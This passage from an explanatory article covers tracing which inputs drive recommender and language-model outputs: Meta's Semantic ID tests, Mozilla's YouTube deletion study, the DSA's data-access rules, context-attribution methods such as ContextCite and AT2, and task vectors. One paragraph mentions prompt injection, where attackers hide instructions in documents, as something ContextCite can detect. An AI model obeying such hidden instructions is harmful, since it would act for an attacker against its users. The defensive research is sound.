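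Adding six features based on Semantic IDs reduced the average difference by 43 percent. The paper doesn't give the average itself, so we can't tell how large the remaining differences are. These differences matter for tracing because a 5 percent effect from deleting an item means little if exact copies differ by 10 percent.

In another live test, the researchers took the ads the system had selected for a user and, half of the time, replaced one of them with a random ad that shared its first few codes. The more codes the two ads shared, the fewer clicks Meta lost. Users therefore respond similarly to ads with similar codes. But the test changed only the recommendations and left users' histories unchanged, so it doesn't show which past interactions led to an ad. The paper reports no test that deletes entries from a person's history.

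### Testing YouTube's controls from outside

The best-known outside test of deletion is Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* from 2022. Its 22,722 volunteers used a browser extension that shared data about their YouTube activity and added a "Stop Recommending" button to video thumbnails. When a volunteer pressed the button, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for a control group, nothing. Mozilla calculated how many unwanted recommendations each kind of feedback prevented.

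| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

In one example from the study, a user watched a video about how eating cookie dough for lunch every week affected a grandmother's bones. After the user removed it from their watch history, YouTube still recommended a video with a title beginning "A Dad Ate 25". Mozilla also found that unwanted recommendations came back over time.

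The control group accounts for changes in recommendations that happen when nobody presses a button. But the percentages measure how well the buttons work, not how much a video contributed to the recommendations. Blocking a channel may simply filter its videos out of the finished list without changing the user vector. Removing a video from the watch history is closer to deleting an item, but outsiders don't know when YouTube recalculates its vectors or whether it keeps other traces of the viewing. Other videos in the history may also support the same recommendations.

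YouTube objected that the study ignored how its systems work. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it said its controls don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. This is a fair point about what the buttons are for, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know why the cookie dough video led to similar videos.

Test accounts allow a cleaner comparison because an auditor can give several accounts the same history, delete one video from some of them and compare the recommendations. The unedited accounts show how much recommendations vary without a deletion. If two unedited accounts share 70 of their first 100 recommendations, and an account with a deletion shares 68 with each, the deletion had little measurable effect. Invented histories may be unrealistic, and although real users can donate theirs, an auditor can't rerun YouTube on an edited version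 of a donated history.

All these accounts have to run at the same time. In a system like Meta's, where half the ads disappear within six days, comparing this week with last week would mix the effect of a deletion with the effects of changes in the catalog. The company may also retrain or replace the model during the study.

### What platforms have to share

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request public data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data, but only to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health, and measures against them. The European Commission's detailed rules for requesting internal data took effect in October 2025. Under these rules, researchers may request, for example, data used to personalize recommendations and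 the results of a platform's A/B tests, which compare versions of a system on randomly chosen users.

Neither the Act nor the rules mention user vectors. A user vector could reasonably count as data used to personalize recommendations, but a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken its security.

To measure contributions, researchers would have to run the recommender on changed histories or get the results of the platform's own tests of this kind. The vectors alone would not be enough. The article separately requires platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommenders, but only to regulators.

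### Removing documents from a prompt

With a language model, a researcher can delete part of the prompt and keep everything else the same. This method, context ablation, takes a lot of computation if the prompt has hundreds of parts and each needs its own run. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the number of runs by removing many parts at once:

- They take the answer that the model gave to the full prompt and keep it fixed.
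- They create shortened prompts by leaving out a random half or so of the sentences each time.
- For each shortened prompt, they calculate the probability p that the model would give the original answer, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value instead of only values between 0 and 1.
- They fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences were present. The weight of each sentence is its contribution.

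Suppose the fitted model starts at −3 and adds 4 if document A is present, 1 for B and 0 for C. With all three, the result is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88 percent. Without A it is −2, or 12 percent, and without B it is 1, or 73 percent.

In one example from the paper, the prompt had 98 sentences and the researchers used only 32 shortened prompts, so an ordinary linear fit would have infinitely many solutions. ContextCite instead uses the lasso, a method that penalizes large weights and sets most weights to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues found for news summaries and answers to questions.

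The researchers tested ContextCite with two language models on three datasets, using up to 1,000 examples from each. Even with only 32 runs per answer, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and two other methods. Attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini. One of the two measures was how well the scores predict the effect of removing random sets of sentences, which favors ContextCite because it learns its scores from such removals.

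ContextCite looks for the sentences that caused an answer, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, the misread sentence should get a high score. This also makes the method useful against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. In the paper's tests, the hidden instructions received the highest score more than 95 percent of the time.

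The sparse fit is less suited to long conversations between users and AI agents. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to a set of conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 runs each, and found that it returned only a few sources. An answer may depend on an earlier message that itself depends on another. Tracing each source back to its own sources raised the share of correct sources found with one model from 41.6 to 85.7 percent.

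### Getting by with fewer runs

To reduce the computation that removal tests require, *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates leave-one-out by reusing earlier computations, testing larger parts of the prompt before smaller ones, and using a smaller model in place of the original.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use attention weights to predict the effects of removals, but first learn how much to rely on each attention head. A transformer has many heads, and each calculates its own weights. When a model was asked for the length of a football player's shortest field goal, one head focused on the three distances in the text, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated words. The method, called AT2, gives each head a coefficient and adjusts these coefficients to predict the effects of random removals on a set of training examples.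 It can then score the parts of a new prompt without removing anything. They report that AT2 is about as accurate as methods that run many removals for every answer, and several times more efficient.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the effect of removing each part of a prompt. The number of model runs they need depends on the desired precision but not on the prompt's length. They give each part a setting from 0 (fully present) to 1 (hidden from the model's attention). Derivatives, which are also used in training, show how the output responds to each setting, and they can be computed for all the settings at once. The method also measures how these responses change when the settings move in random directions, and uses this to estimate the effect of moving a single part's setting to 1.

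The guarantee holds only if the output is stable, meaning the more complicated terms in its response to the dials shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues checked this with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on a single prompt containing 12 passages. One passage contained the answer, and they measured its effect directly instead of estimating it. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and acknowledge that 12 ordinary runs might have been faster. Hiding a passage also differs slightly from deleting it, because the words after it keep their positions.

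### When documents repeat each other

Retrieved documents often contain the same facts, so leave-one-out can miss every document that contains a given fact. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) gives an example. Removing random subsets helps if there are only two copies. Suppose ContextCite's measure, log(p/(1 − p)), is 2 if at least one of two documents with the answer is present, and −2 if both are missing. Leave-one-out gives each document a score of 0, but a linear fit to all four combinations gives each a weight of 2.

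With ten copies, the weight falls to 4/512, or about 0.008, because at least one other copy is nearly always present. The chance that any of 32 random prompts lacks all ten is only 3 percent. ContextCite would then usually rate all of these documents as unimportant, although the answer depends entirely on them. An engineer who suspects this problem should group similar documents and remove each group together.

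Shapley values would give each of the ten copies 0.4, but *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that calculating them exactly is feasible only for a small number of documents. Another option is a model with interaction terms. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) reports that such models agree 25 percent better with leave-one-out results than linear models do, but agreement with leave-one-out is a questionable goal when items are redundant.

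Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue the opposite, that repetition should not earn credit. Their score measures how much information a part of the prompt provides about the output beyond what the other parts provide. In their example, two people tell a pedestrian to turn left, and the first should get the credit and the second almost none. But their proof gives exact duplicates zero each, so neither person would get credit. They also claim that adding a redundant passage leaves all other scores unchanged, which can't be true of the passage it duplicates.

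A model can also have an item's information in its memory, where nobody can delete it. If a document states that Paris is the capital of France, removing the document won't change the model's answer. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when both memory and the prompt were sufficient, models relied on the prompt in 87.1 percent of cases. A removal test could miss this reliance on the prompt, because the model can answer from memory once the document is gone.

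### Swapping task vectors

A prompt can also consist of worked examples, such as "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", from which the model has to infer that the task is to name opposites. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) showed that a language model condenses such examples into a single internal vector, which researchers can read out at the last arrow.

To test what this vector does, researchers insert it into a prompt without examples, such as "big →". If the model answers "small", the vector must carry the task, because nothing else in the prompt specifies it. Swapping in a vector from translation examples should produce a translation instead. Dong, Jiang and colleagues ran the insertion test on a range of tasks with Llama-13B in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025). Without examples, accuracy was 10 percent, and inserting the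 vector raised it to 72 percent.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the vector as independent of the particular examples. Dong and colleagues instead suggest that it works like a single example that is a weighted sum of the originals. They derived this from simplified transformers and conjecture that it holds for real ones.

Their theory predicts that the blended example cannot teach some tasks, such as switching the case of letters. In the simplified model, a single example (x, y) can only teach a rule whose outputs all lie along one line. Switching case turns "a" into "A" and "A" into "a", so the vectors for both must lie on that line, which makes one a multiple c of the other. Switching twice restores the original, so c² = 1, and c is either 1 or −1. The blended example can therefore teach copying (c = 1) or reversal (c = −1), but no other two-way task.

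The results for Llama-7B with ten examples broadly fit this prediction.

| Task | Accuracy with all examples | Accuracy with task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Uppercase to lowercase | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Both directions mixed | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Copying letters | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Opposites | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| English and French, both directions mixed | 0.54 | 0.35 |

The clearest result comes from the mixed letter task, where the model usually named the right letter but guessed whether it was upper or lower case. The translation result is weaker evidence because the model did badly even with all the examples.

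Using several task vectors helps a little. On two-way tasks with four examples in the prompt, Llama-13B had an accuracy of 67.2 percent. Inserting one task vector at the last arrow raised this to 70.4 percent, and inserting a different one at every arrow raised it to 72.5 percent.

Dong and colleagues also changed one example at a time and measured how far the task vector moved. Changing later examples generally moved it more than changing earlier ones, as their theory predicts. To find out whether an example also affected the answer, a researcher would have to insert the changed vector and run the model again.
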